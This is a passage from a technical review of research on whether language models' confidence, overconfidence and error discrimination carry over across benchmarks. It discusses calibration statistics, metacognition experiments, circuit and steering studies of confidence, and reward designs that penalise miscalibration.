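The models' ranking by overconfidence is about as consistent across these sets as their ranking by average confidence, for which the median correlation was 0.63. With 11 models, though, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.87. The three correlations with LSAT-AR also depend on GPT-o3, the least overconfident model on every set. Without GPT-o3, those three fall to between −0.13 and 0.16, and the median of all six correlations falls to 0.39.

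The trouble with LSAT-AR is that ability gets in the way. Write $c$ for a model's mean confidence and $a$ for its accuracy, with subscripts for the two benchmarks. Overconfidence is $c-a$, so its covariance over models has four parts:

$$\text{Cov}(c_1-a_1,\;c_2-a_2)=\text{Cov}(c_1,c_2)+\text{Cov}(a_1,a_2)-\text{Cov}(c_1,a_2)-\text{Cov}(a_1,c_2)$$

The first term reflects consistent confidence and the second reflects consistent ability. The last two terms reduce the total when the models that are confident on one benchmark are accurate on the other. On SciQ and SAT-EN, nearly all the models score well, so accuracy contributes little and the confidence term makes up 80% of the total. The models that were more confident on SAT-EN, a reading test, were also much better at LSAT-AR, a logic test. The term for that relationship is larger than the confidence term, which is why the correlation between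 these two benchmarks is 0.84 for confidence but 0.26 for overconfidence.

In the ECE column, the models' order by calibration error is not consistent across benchmarks, and on two pairs it is close to reversed. These correlations are approximate because the published ECEs have only two decimals. The order changes because confidence is consistent. Extra confidence makes calibration worse on BoolQ, where ten of the 11 models are overconfident, but better on SciQ and SAT-EN, where ten of the 11 are underconfident. GPT-o3, which is cautious on both trivia and science, has the lowest ECE of all the models on BoolQ (0.04) and the highest on SciQ (0.15).

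So ranking models by calibration error on one benchmark poorly predicts their ranking on another, at least for these models from 2024 and 2025. Signed overconfidence is more consistent across benchmarks because it shows whether each model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Discrimination across the subjects of one exam

Discrimination doesn't have this problem in the same form, because adding a constant to a model's confidence doesn't change its AUROC. Discrimination could therefore be consistent across benchmarks even if calibration isn't.

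Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured it for 33 models on 1,500 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli sorted the subjects into six groups of 250 items and computed an AUROC for each model in each group:

| Subject group | Mean AUROC over 33 models | Models with their best AUROC here |
|---|---|---|
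| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 |

The applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, ranked first in all 500 repetitions with resampled items. Formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two in more than 90%. Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, because the applied questions had the lowest average accuracy. Cacioli suggests that a professional question often depends on recalling a specific fact, while plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer on a formal one, but doesn't test this explanation.

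An earlier study by Cacioli, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), had similar results with different questions. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the confidence of all four models was least informative about science and technology, and for three of them it was most informative about pop culture.

These are differences between subjects that many models share, so they say little about whether one model discriminates better than another everywhere. Cacioli's table of 198 AUROCs allows the calculation that the previous section made for confidence. The mean square for differences between models is 0.0357, and the mean square for the remainder is 0.0046. With six subject groups, the consistency ICC is

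$$\frac{0.0357-0.0046}{0.0357+5\times0.0046}=0.53$$

This ICC equals the one for mean confidence on the four ordinary question sets, but four small Gemma 3 models inflate it. Their AUROCs are close to 0.5 in nearly every subject, and without them the ICC drops to 0.29. The comparison also favors discrimination, because subjects within one exam, all tested with the same prompt, differ less than separate benchmarks do.

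However, noise makes the results look somewhat less consistent than they are. AUROC compares a model's confidence on right and wrong answers, and good models give few wrong ones. The median cell has 20 errors, and the smallest has two. The median 95% interval is 0.20 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. Error of that size would account for more than half of the remainder. So when a model seems good at judging its own answers in law and bad at it in physics, much of the difference may be chance.

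Cacioli checked this by splitting the items randomly into two halves. A model's overall AUROC on one half predicted its AUROC on the other half well, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. The shape of its profile across the six subject groups was much less consistent between halves, with a median correlation of 0.16. Cacioli therefore warns against using any individual model's profile.

A few contrasts are too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the two intervals are far apart. Yet the same model was one of the five reasoning models whose confidence closely tracked the true probabilities in LifeEval, with an average correlation of 0.94 in Michael and colleagues' data. Unlike science questions, LifeEval prompts indicate how hard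 the question is, and this model also seems to have learned the life tables.

Discrimination isn't fully separable from ability either. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. Cacioli examined the 321 items that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model answered 83% of them correctly, and its confidence on the rest was barely lower. Its AUROC improved mainly because it correctly answered items on which the older model had been confidently wrong. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, AUROC rose less, from 0.708 to 0.798, but confidence on the remaining mistakes fell by eight points.

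### Twenty models, keeping or withdrawing answers

MMLU is a single exam. For a test that changes the task itself, Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items in six tracks based on experiments from cognitive science. They include learning the meanings of invented words, following what someone else believes, and comparing magnitudes. After each answer in five of the tracks, the model had to keep the answer or withdraw it. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

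$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

A model that keeps everything or withdraws everything scores 0. For a two-way choice like this, AUROC is $(1+\Delta)/2$, so a $\Delta$ of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.7.

Cacioli classified 12 of the 20 models as behaving differently in different tracks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the most, with a delta that ranged from 8% on learning to 93% on the magnitude task. If results can change that much between tasks, it seems to mean little to say in general that a model "knows what it knows".

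But the 93% is based on only two errors, since Sonnet 4.6 got 97.7% of the 88 magnitude items right. Withdrawing both errors and six of its 86 right answers gives a delta of 93%. If it had kept one of the two errors, the delta would have been 43%. The next most striking case, GLM-5's 59% on social reasoning, is based on five errors.

A summary over all the models is less fragile. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well several tests agree, was 0.54 over the six tracks. If the tracks have equal variance, their average correlation is about 0.16. This is much lower than the 0.5 that Moran and Whiting report for base rates, though having few errors per track would lower the measured correlation regardless of its true value.

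In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) re-examined the battery and found that the sixth track, which had free-text answers, was badly graded. Of its 168 supposed errors, 83 were correct answers in a different notation, such as a chemical formula with a subscript. The grading program had also recorded DeepSeek-R1's refusals to answer as confident mistakes. After removing this track, Cacioli classified each model's keep-or-withdraw signal as usable or not. Only six of the 20 classifications were reliably the same when repeated on half of the items.

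The base rate did stay steady, at least for the extreme models. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers over the five tracks, and DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% in each. These six models had a nearly constant policy over very different tasks, and the prominence of Gemini matches Moran and Whiting's finding. Most of these models answer most items correctly, so keeping nearly everything is a sensible policy, and ability could partly explain why the Gemini models do it. Ability can't explain DeepSeek-R1's policy, since it made only six errors on 452 items and withdrew 95% of its right answers.

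With a different probe, DeepSeek-R1 looks like one of the most confident models available rather than the most cautious. In Michael and colleagues' tables, its mean confidence is between 87% and almost 100% on the four ordinary question sets. However, the two studies may have used different releases of the model.

Discrimination also fails to carry over. Across the 20 models in both of Cacioli's studies, AUROC on the battery had a rank correlation of 0.00 with AUROC on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models were acceptable at withdrawing wrong answers, but their stated confidence on MMLU was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With only 20 models, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.44, and the models made few errors on the battery, which makes the estimate less reliable. The comparison also changes both the benchmark and the probe. A yes-or-no decision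 shows only whether a model's confidence is above a threshold, so if it nearly always is, the decision loses distinctions that a 0–100 scale would keep.

Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models cites early evidence that the quality of a model's self-assessment depends on the domain. That evidence is Cacioli's, so the survey doesn't add independent support for the claim.

### Does the more confident model do better?

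A person choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with higher confidence on a question is more likely to answer it correctly. Average confidence doesn't help with this, because it had little relation to models' accuracy in Pareto AI's SQuAD data. But two models with the same average confidence could still each have higher confidence on the questions they can answer.

Moran and Whiting call this individuated metacognition, and they measure it with pairwise calibration (a kind of discrimination, despite the name). For models A and B and item $i$, let

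$$x_i=c_{Ai}-c_{Bi},\qquad y_i=z_{Ai}-z_{Bi}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a claim to be able to answer and $z$ is 1 for a right answer. Both differences are −1, 0 or 1. Pairwise calibration is Kendall's tau-b between them over the items:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_x)(P-T_y)}}$$

Here $P=N(N-1)/2$ is the number of pairs of items. $C$ is the number of pairs in which the item with the higher $x$ also has the higher $y$, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower $y$. $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied on $x$ and on $y$.

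An example gives a feel for the scale. Of 100 items, suppose that only A claims to be able to answer 20, and that A and B make the same claim on the other 80. A succeeds where B fails on 5 of the 20 (25%) and on 17 of the 80 (21%), and on all the remaining items they do equally well. Then $C=5\times63=315$ and $D=15\times17=255$, so

$$\tau_b=\frac{315-255}{\sqrt{(20\times80)(22\times78)}}=0.036$$

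This is almost exactly the average of 0.037 that Moran and Whiting found on SQuAD. The average was 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MATH. A claim that comes from only one of the two models has little value.

The values are low even though each model's confidence has some relation to its own success. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ splits in the same way as that of overconfidence, into the link between each model's confidence and its own success minus the link between each model's confidence and the *other* model's success. To remove the second part, Moran and Whiting kept each model's pairs of confidence and correctness together but shuffled which items they belonged to. The resulting values were clearly higher than the real ones on every benchmark but MATH. So in the real data, A's confidence also predicts B's success, which cancels most of the signal.

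The remaining pairwise calibration could come from differences in ability between the models. If B refused every question and always said it couldn't answer, $x$ would just be A's confidence and $y$ would just be A's correctness, so the pair would get a good score merely because A can tell easy questions from hard ones. Smaller gaps in ability should have a smaller effect of the same kind. Moran and Whiting therefore restricted the comparison to models of similar accuracy, and pairwise calibration vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

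### Working out the answer first

On MATH, pairwise calibration stayed at about the same level however closely Moran and Whiting matched the models. They traced this to the reasoning models' tendency to try to solve the problem before answering the probe, so it is not good evidence of real self-knowledge.

They detected this with a score for signs of working out an answer, such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and phrases that announce a solution. The median tau-b was 0.129 for pairs in which only one model had training in reasoning, but much smaller and not statistically significant for pairs in which both or neither did. If both models can work out the answer, neither gains an informational advantage by doing so.

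The explanation is persuasive, but it relies on a rough detector and on sorting models by their public documentation. Splitting the pairs into groups also makes a small effect harder to detect. A cleaner test would forbid any working before the yes or no and check whether the signal disappears. Whether a model's knowledge comes from introspection or from trying the problem first matters a lot for consistency, because a reasoning model's yes on MATH and its yes on SQuAD may come from different processes. Someone who uses the model may not care about the difference, and trying a problem is a good way to find out whether you can solve it.

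Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgement with the crowd's. They put the same confidence question to a typical model 20 times and used its share of yeses to predict whether it would be right. Then they used the average yes-rate of all the models instead:

| Model and benchmark | AUROC, own yeses | AUROC, all models' yeses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQuAD | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.632 | 0.630 |
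| GPT-4o, MATH | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LegalBench | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The crowd did better in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. GPT-4o appears three times, and its own discrimination was similar on two of the benchmarks and better on the third. Its calibration was far less steady than that in Michael and colleagues' data, though one model is weak evidence.

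### Letting a teammate answer

All these results depend on what models report when asked about their confidence. A model might have useful information about its own abilities but be bad at putting it into words. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' behavior instead, using a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. The model can learn how good the teammate is from a record of earlier questions in the prompt. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate. Ackerman identified those questions with a separate test.

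Ackerman tested seventeen models on four question sets. Two were GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. Ackerman made the other two by switching the formats, so that each subject appeared in both formats. A similar design could separate the effects of subject and format in the studies of average confidence.

The measure was the correlation between being right on the earlier test and choosing to answer in the game, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. Many of the models had a positive correlation, and newer ones did better. But the highest correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets. On average, neither the subject nor the format made a significant difference, but different models succeeded on different sets.

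A second analysis measured how well the models used whatever signal they had. For models that provide token probabilities, Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the answer options, which measures how widely the probability is spread over them. The correlation then rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. In another game, a model had to change an answer after being told it was wrong, without seeing what it had said before. Some recent models had modest success, but they weren't always the ones that delegated well.

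This is largely compatible with the claim Moran and Whiting make in their title, that models show no signs of individuated metacognition. Ackerman controlled for visible features of the questions and, for some models, for their guess at how many educated people would know the answer, but not for how difficult the questions are for other models. A model could delegate sensibly by using a sense of difficulty that most language models share, and Moran and Whiting would count that as shared knowledge. The findings conflict only if some of Ackerman's effect would remain after controlling for difficulty to other models.

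Unlike most self-reports, the games also separate discrimination from how often a model delegates overall. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, but some were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this reluctance may come from post-training. Such a model could have a decent internal signal of whether its answer is right and still answer nearly everything itself, like the models in Cacioli's battery that keep nearly every answer.

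### The same question about people

Psychologists have found that a person's average confidence tends to carry over from one kind of test to another, and does so more reliably than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is sure of their vocabulary answers is usually sure of their answers about shapes, but may be good at spotting their mistakes on only one of the two tests.

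Cacioli cites human research on the second half of this, including a 2014 study in which Fleming and colleagues tested patients with damage to the front of the brain. The damage impaired the patients' discrimination in one domain but not in others, which is hard to explain if a single faculty judges everything.

Language models fit this pattern in the battery, where some kept or withdrew answers at nearly the same rate in every track, while discrimination agreed only weakly between tracks. They fit it less well on MMLU, where discrimination was about as consistent across subjects as average confidence is across ordinary question sets. A proper comparison with people would need to measure both confidence and discrimination in the same models, with one probe, on several separate benchmarks, and no study here does that.

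The research on humans also suggests that "overconfidence" may be too broad a word. Michael and colleagues point out that psychologists distinguish overestimating how well you did from being too certain of whatever you believe. A student who is wrongly convinced of having failed an exam is too certain of an estimate that is too low. Asking a model for the probability that each answer is right can't separate these two kinds of overconfidence. Asking it to predict its total score on a benchmark and say how sure it is of that prediction could show whether one kind is more consistent than the other.

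## Whether one internal mechanism sets confidence across tasks

A model could be confident about both trivia and mathematics because one part of it raises confidence on every subject, or because training happened to affect two unrelated parts in the same way. Researchers can try to determine which explanation is right in open models by inspecting and altering their internal computations.

If confidence is a trait of the whole model, the same parts should raise it on every dataset and in every format, whereas if it depends on the task, the parts that raise it should differ between tasks. But a shared mechanism wouldn't be enough to prove that confidence is a trait, because the same mechanism could raise confidence on some tasks and lower it on others. To explain why some models are more confident than others on every task, the mechanism would also need a usual setting that differs between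 models.

### Activations, steering and circuits

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. Attention heads update this list with information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks update it by transforming the information at that token alone.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activation space. Researchers typically find one by subtracting the average activations when the model isn't confident from the average when it is. They can add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its stated confidence rises. In circuit analysis, they look for the components and connections behind a behaviour, often by swapping in activations from a slightly different prompt and measuring how the output changes.

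### The same components on three datasets

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used circuit analysis to test whether the same model components inflate confidence on different datasets. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on PopQA (14,267 factual questions), MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and NQOpen (3,610 questions from Google searches). The models answered each question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

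For each wrong answer the model gave, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which it appeared to have answered correctly. For example, they changed Henry Feilden's occupation from "architect" to "politician". They kept only the cases where the model was much less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one.

To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, they used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If $\ell_c$ is the logit for the first token of the number $c$, the preference for high confidence is

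$$S=\frac16\sum_{c\in\{70,75,80,85,90,99\}}\ell_c-\frac16\sum_{c\in\{0,10,15,20,25,30\}}\ell_c$$

Changes in $S$ correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama on PopQA. The researchers then scored every connection from a component $a$ to a component $b$:

$$\text{score}(a\to b)=\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}}-\text{out}_a^{\text{right}}\bigr)\cdot\overline{\frac{\partial S}{\partial\,\text{in}_b}}$$

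The bracketed term is the change in $a$'s output between the two versions of the conversation. The other term is how much $S$ changes per unit change in $b$'s input, averaged over five steps between the versions. If an output changes by 2 and each unit of change raises $S$ by 0.5, the connection scores 1. A component's score is the sum of its connections' scores.

Eight components ranked in the top ten on all three datasets in Qwen, and seven did in Llama. Zhao and colleagues describe the overlap as at least 80% in both models, which is true of any two datasets but not of all three in Llama. The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. Each model has between 600 and 700 components, and even two random lists of ten drawn only from the MLP blocks would share just three or four.

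The shared components also causally affect $S$. In Llama, replacing the activations of any one of six components lowered $S$, and all six are among the seven that recur on every dataset. Cutting the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of $S$ on PopQA and NQOpen. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine of the top ten components were the same on those two datasets.

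This is good evidence for a mechanism that works across subjects, but its scope is narrow. When the researchers repeated the search on cases where the right answer *raised* confidence, none of the original top ten components appeared. They expected a different circuit for the opposite effect, but a single mechanism that sets confidence should presumably help both raise and lower it.

Rewording the confidence question changed the top components at least as much as switching datasets did. Eight or nine of Qwen's top ten components stayed in the top ten when the dataset changed from PopQA to another, compared with six to eight when the question was reworded on PopQA.

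The components also don't seem to detect errors. Replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer of the same type lowered $S$ by 7.7, while replacing it with the right answer lowered $S$ by 8.5. Both tests identified the same ten components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence relates to a model's commitment to its answer.

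### What happens when researchers change the top ten

The researchers then altered the top ten components while the model rated its confidence, which left its answers unchanged. In one method, they replaced each component's activations with an average from the conversations containing the right answer. In the other, they subtracted a multiple of an overconfidence direction. These are the ECEs on the full datasets, with the same steering strength of 0.6 throughout:

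| Model | Dataset | Unaltered | Replaced by average | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Steering improved calibration in all six cases, which suggests that these components strongly influence average confidence. But it doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes, because lowering every score also improves the calibration of a very overconfident model.

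On PopQA, replacing Llama's activations gave a lower ECE than steering at a strength of 0.5 (0.018 against 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146). Since the answers were the same, replacement probably brought average confidence closer to accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to labelled answers and uses it to adjust the reported scores afterwards, had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four combinations of model and dataset where the two were compared.

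Zhao and colleagues also don't report applying a direction from one dataset to another, which would be a stronger test of generality than finding similar lists of components.

### Words, abstentions and numbers

All three datasets used a score from 0 to 99, so some of the overlap could come from the way a model writes numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed the format. The study gave Qwen3-4B 450 short logic stories, such as one about a stamp hidden in one of three cases. The clues settled the question in 150 stories but not in the other 300, where the model should have expressed uncertainty.

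The model was never wrongly uncertain, but it was often wrongly certain. The last column shows what happened when the researchers amplified a set of internal features associated with uncertainty:

| Format | What counted as uncertain | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | "might" or "could" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Anything below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

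On the same stories, the model therefore seems fairly careful when it answers in words but highly overconfident when it gives a number. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the 14% leaves out 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. The model also had to rate its confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question", so a 5 could have meant it was sure that the clues didn't settle the matter.

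Mazzaccara and colleagues found the features using transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP block with many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and also pushed the model towards "might" or "could". They searched using only ordinary words, then tripled the activity of the top 20 features in every format.

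The same features clearly affect words and abstention, although most of the abstention errors remained. They also had some effect in Chinese and Italian. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the features generalise to all three formats, but correcting one numerical error out of 241 is hardly evidence of that. In those errors, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, so the features may have been too weak to change the outcome, or numerical scores may depend on different features. Searching separately for features in the numerical format could show which explanation is right.

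The study also found that suppressing the 20 uncertainty features made the model wrongly certain in every story where it had been correctly uncertain. Nothing changed in the other stories when the top 20 certainty features were suppressed. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that certainty is the default, produced by many features together, and that a few dedicated features override it.

This may not contradict the small set of confidence-raising components that Zhao and colleagues found, because the studies analyzed very different units. A single MLP block contains thousands of transcoder features, so a few blocks can include a very broad set of features. The studies also used different models and tasks.

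### Confidence stored after the answer

Evidence from a larger model suggests that formats have more in common than the numerical result implies. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence at the line break just after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. It then retrieves the result when asked for the rating.

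In one experiment, replacing the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from the same place after a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The line break had a similar role for verbal categories and for scores from 0 to 100, on trivia, mathematics and MMLU. Most of the results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, so it was not just a summary of those probabilities.

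Finding confidence information at the same location across tasks doesn't show that confidence is set the same way in each, or even that the information follows a single route. With a short prompt, stopping the model from attending to the line break changed about 21% of its ratings, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring token. With the longer prompt for verbal categories, blocking the line break had no more effect than blocking the neighbouring token. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information can also travel through the text in between, and describe retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one.

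This mechanism also needs an answer to evaluate, so it can't explain a yes or no given before the model attempts the question. A model's confidence before and after an attempt may therefore have different sources, which is another reason not to mix the two when correlating base rates.

### One model imitating nineteen others

None of these experiments compares many models. Pareto AI tried to do so by having one model imitate the others. The researchers asked Mistral-7B whether it could answer SQuAD questions and built a steering vector from the difference between its average activations for yes and for no. For each of 19 other models, they looked for the steering strength at which Mistral-7B's answers best matched that model's.

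The match was roughly 80%. The best strength was also closely related to each model's threshold, the difficulty at which the model stops claiming to know the answer (R² = 0.78).

Much of that R² follows from the design. A threshold is a yes-rate on a different scale, and steering raises Mistral-7B's yes-rate, so imitating a model with a higher yes-rate takes more steering. Any direction that reliably raised the yes-rate should show a similar pattern, even one unrelated to confidence.

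The 80% is harder to interpret without each model's yes-rate $p$. If two models both answer yes to a share $p$ of the items but choose them independently, they agree on a share

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

The agreement expected by chance is 50% when a model says yes half the time ($p = 0.5$) but 82% when it says yes 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$). Agreement of 80% would therefore be no evidence of a shared estimate of difficulty in the second case. In the first, it would imply a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.81, which is strong evidence of one.

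The experiment shows that one model can reproduce the rates at which other models answer yes, but those models could arrive at the same rates through different mechanisms. To show a common mechanism, the researchers would have to examine the other models' activations, which outsiders can't access for closed models.

The experiment is also self-reported by a company and covers a single benchmark. It does not appear in the main text of the later paper by Moran and Whiting, or in the appendices on additional analyses, methods and prompts.

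### A direction that carries over to other datasets

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested what Pareto AI didn't: whether a direction from one benchmark works on others. They used base models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that they could solve a problem. They built a steering vector from MATH alone and applied it to MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. These are the mean confidences, averaged over those three datasets:

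| Model | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 22 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 39 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 61 | 65 |

For Llama and Mistral, a direction found on mathematics questions also had a very large effect on confidence in trivia and general knowledge. This is the clearest evidence that one internal mechanism can change confidence across subjects. The effect was small in Qwen. In another test, Qwen's confidence moved by 63 points on MATH but by no more than 22 on any other dataset, so its mechanism seems to depend much more on the task.

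The vector was built by adding notes to the prompt to produce high or low confidence. Some of these notes told the model to keep its confidence below 20 or 30 for most problems, so the vector may represent compliance with an instruction to give a low number. If so, it would be useful for controlling confidence but would not necessarily explain why one model is normally more confident than another.

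The unsteered figures are more relevant to that question. Qwen was the most confident, Mistral second and Llama third on all four datasets. If the order on each dataset were random, the chance of getting the same order on all four would be 1 in 216. These are base models, so the order can't come from the later reward training that Moran and Whiting suggest influences confidence.

But the comparison covers only three models, and the figures are unstable. Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU is 48.5% in one set of results and 18.7% in another, and Miao and Ungar don't explain the difference. The three models rank in the same order in both sets, but Llama's 30-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models.

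### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar's main result is about how a model's stated confidence relates to its chance of being right. They estimated each model's accuracy on a question by having it answer 50 times, then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted this accuracy. They call this the calibration signal, although it predicts accuracy, not whether confidence matches accuracy. They found another direction that predicted stated confidence.

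In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer. Several directions can carry the same information, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten that best predicted accuracy. The remaining activations predicted stated confidence almost as well, retaining 96% to 99% of the original R².

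The separation is cleaner with some methods than with others. With differences between average activations, the similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. The relationship between confidence and accuracy inside a model can therefore change with the prompt.

A result from another model also suggests that activations contain information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while a simple classifier using its activations reached 0.805.

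If the directions really are separate, it should be possible to change a model's confidence without changing its internal signal of accuracy. Let $h$ be the activations, $w$ the direction that predicts accuracy and $v$ the steering vector for confidence. Steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the prediction of accuracy to

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

The last term is zero when $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular, so steering of any strength leaves the prediction unchanged. A model could then have a general level of confidence largely unrelated to its ability, as the trait view requires. Training could also improve the accuracy signal without making stated confidence more informative.

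But moving confidence up or down by a constant isn't enough to calibrate a model, because the right correction depends on the question. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 on two questions, and its chances of being right are 0.3 and 0.8. Lowering its confidence by 0.6 corrects the figure for the harder question but makes the model badly underconfident on the easier one.

Miao and Ungar therefore predicted accuracy from the activations for each question, then chose the steering strength that would make the model's stated confidence match. On MATH, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They didn't test the full method on other datasets, where both the accuracy predictor and the steering would have to carry over. The method also needs access to the model's activations for every question, and it doesn't teach the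 model to use the accuracy estimate on its own.

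## Whether training and prompting change confidence on every benchmark

Miao and Ungar changed confidence on several benchmarks by steering activations, but developers usually change models by training or prompting them. To test the trait view, we need to know whether training or prompting a model on some tasks also changes its confidence on others.

### What a general shift would look like

The threshold model makes a prediction that such a test could refute. A model with threshold $t$ answers yes to a share $\Phi(t)$ of the items. If an intervention raises the threshold by the same amount $\delta$ on every benchmark and changes nothing else, then

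$$p_{\text{after}}=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{before}})+\delta\bigr)$$

With $\delta=0.5$, three benchmarks would change like this:

| Benchmark | Yes-rate before | Yes-rate after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.16 | 0.31 | +15 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.69 | +19 |
| Easy | 0.84 | 0.93 | +9 |

The shift is the same on the easy and medium benchmarks when measured on the probit scale, but not in percentage points. Someone who compared only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the intervention worked much better on the medium benchmark.

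The model also predicts that, out of 1,000 answers on the medium benchmark, about 190 would change from no to yes and none from yes to no. Since every item seems exactly as hard as before, a graded confidence score would separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. An intervention that improves discrimination must therefore have done something other than move a threshold.

Most papers on training report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. The two figures do give an upper limit, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy:

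$$\text{mean confidence}\le\text{accuracy}+\text{ECE}$$

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average equals this limit.

### Why rewards should affect confidence

As shown earlier, a penalty of $k$ for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when the chance $p$ of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$. Some developers also pay the model for abstaining. If that pays $a$, answering is better when

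$$p-(1-p)k>a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{a+k}{1+k}$$

Paying 0.5 for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, therefore sets the same threshold of 50% as a penalty of 1 with no payment.

A model that receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise averages $p$, its probability of being right, whether it claims to be 10% or 100% sure. This reward therefore doesn't correct overconfidence, but that alone doesn't explain why overconfidence would grow.

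Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the stated figure count by subtracting a Brier penalty. If the model states confidence $q$, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $z-(q-z)^2$. Its expected value is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

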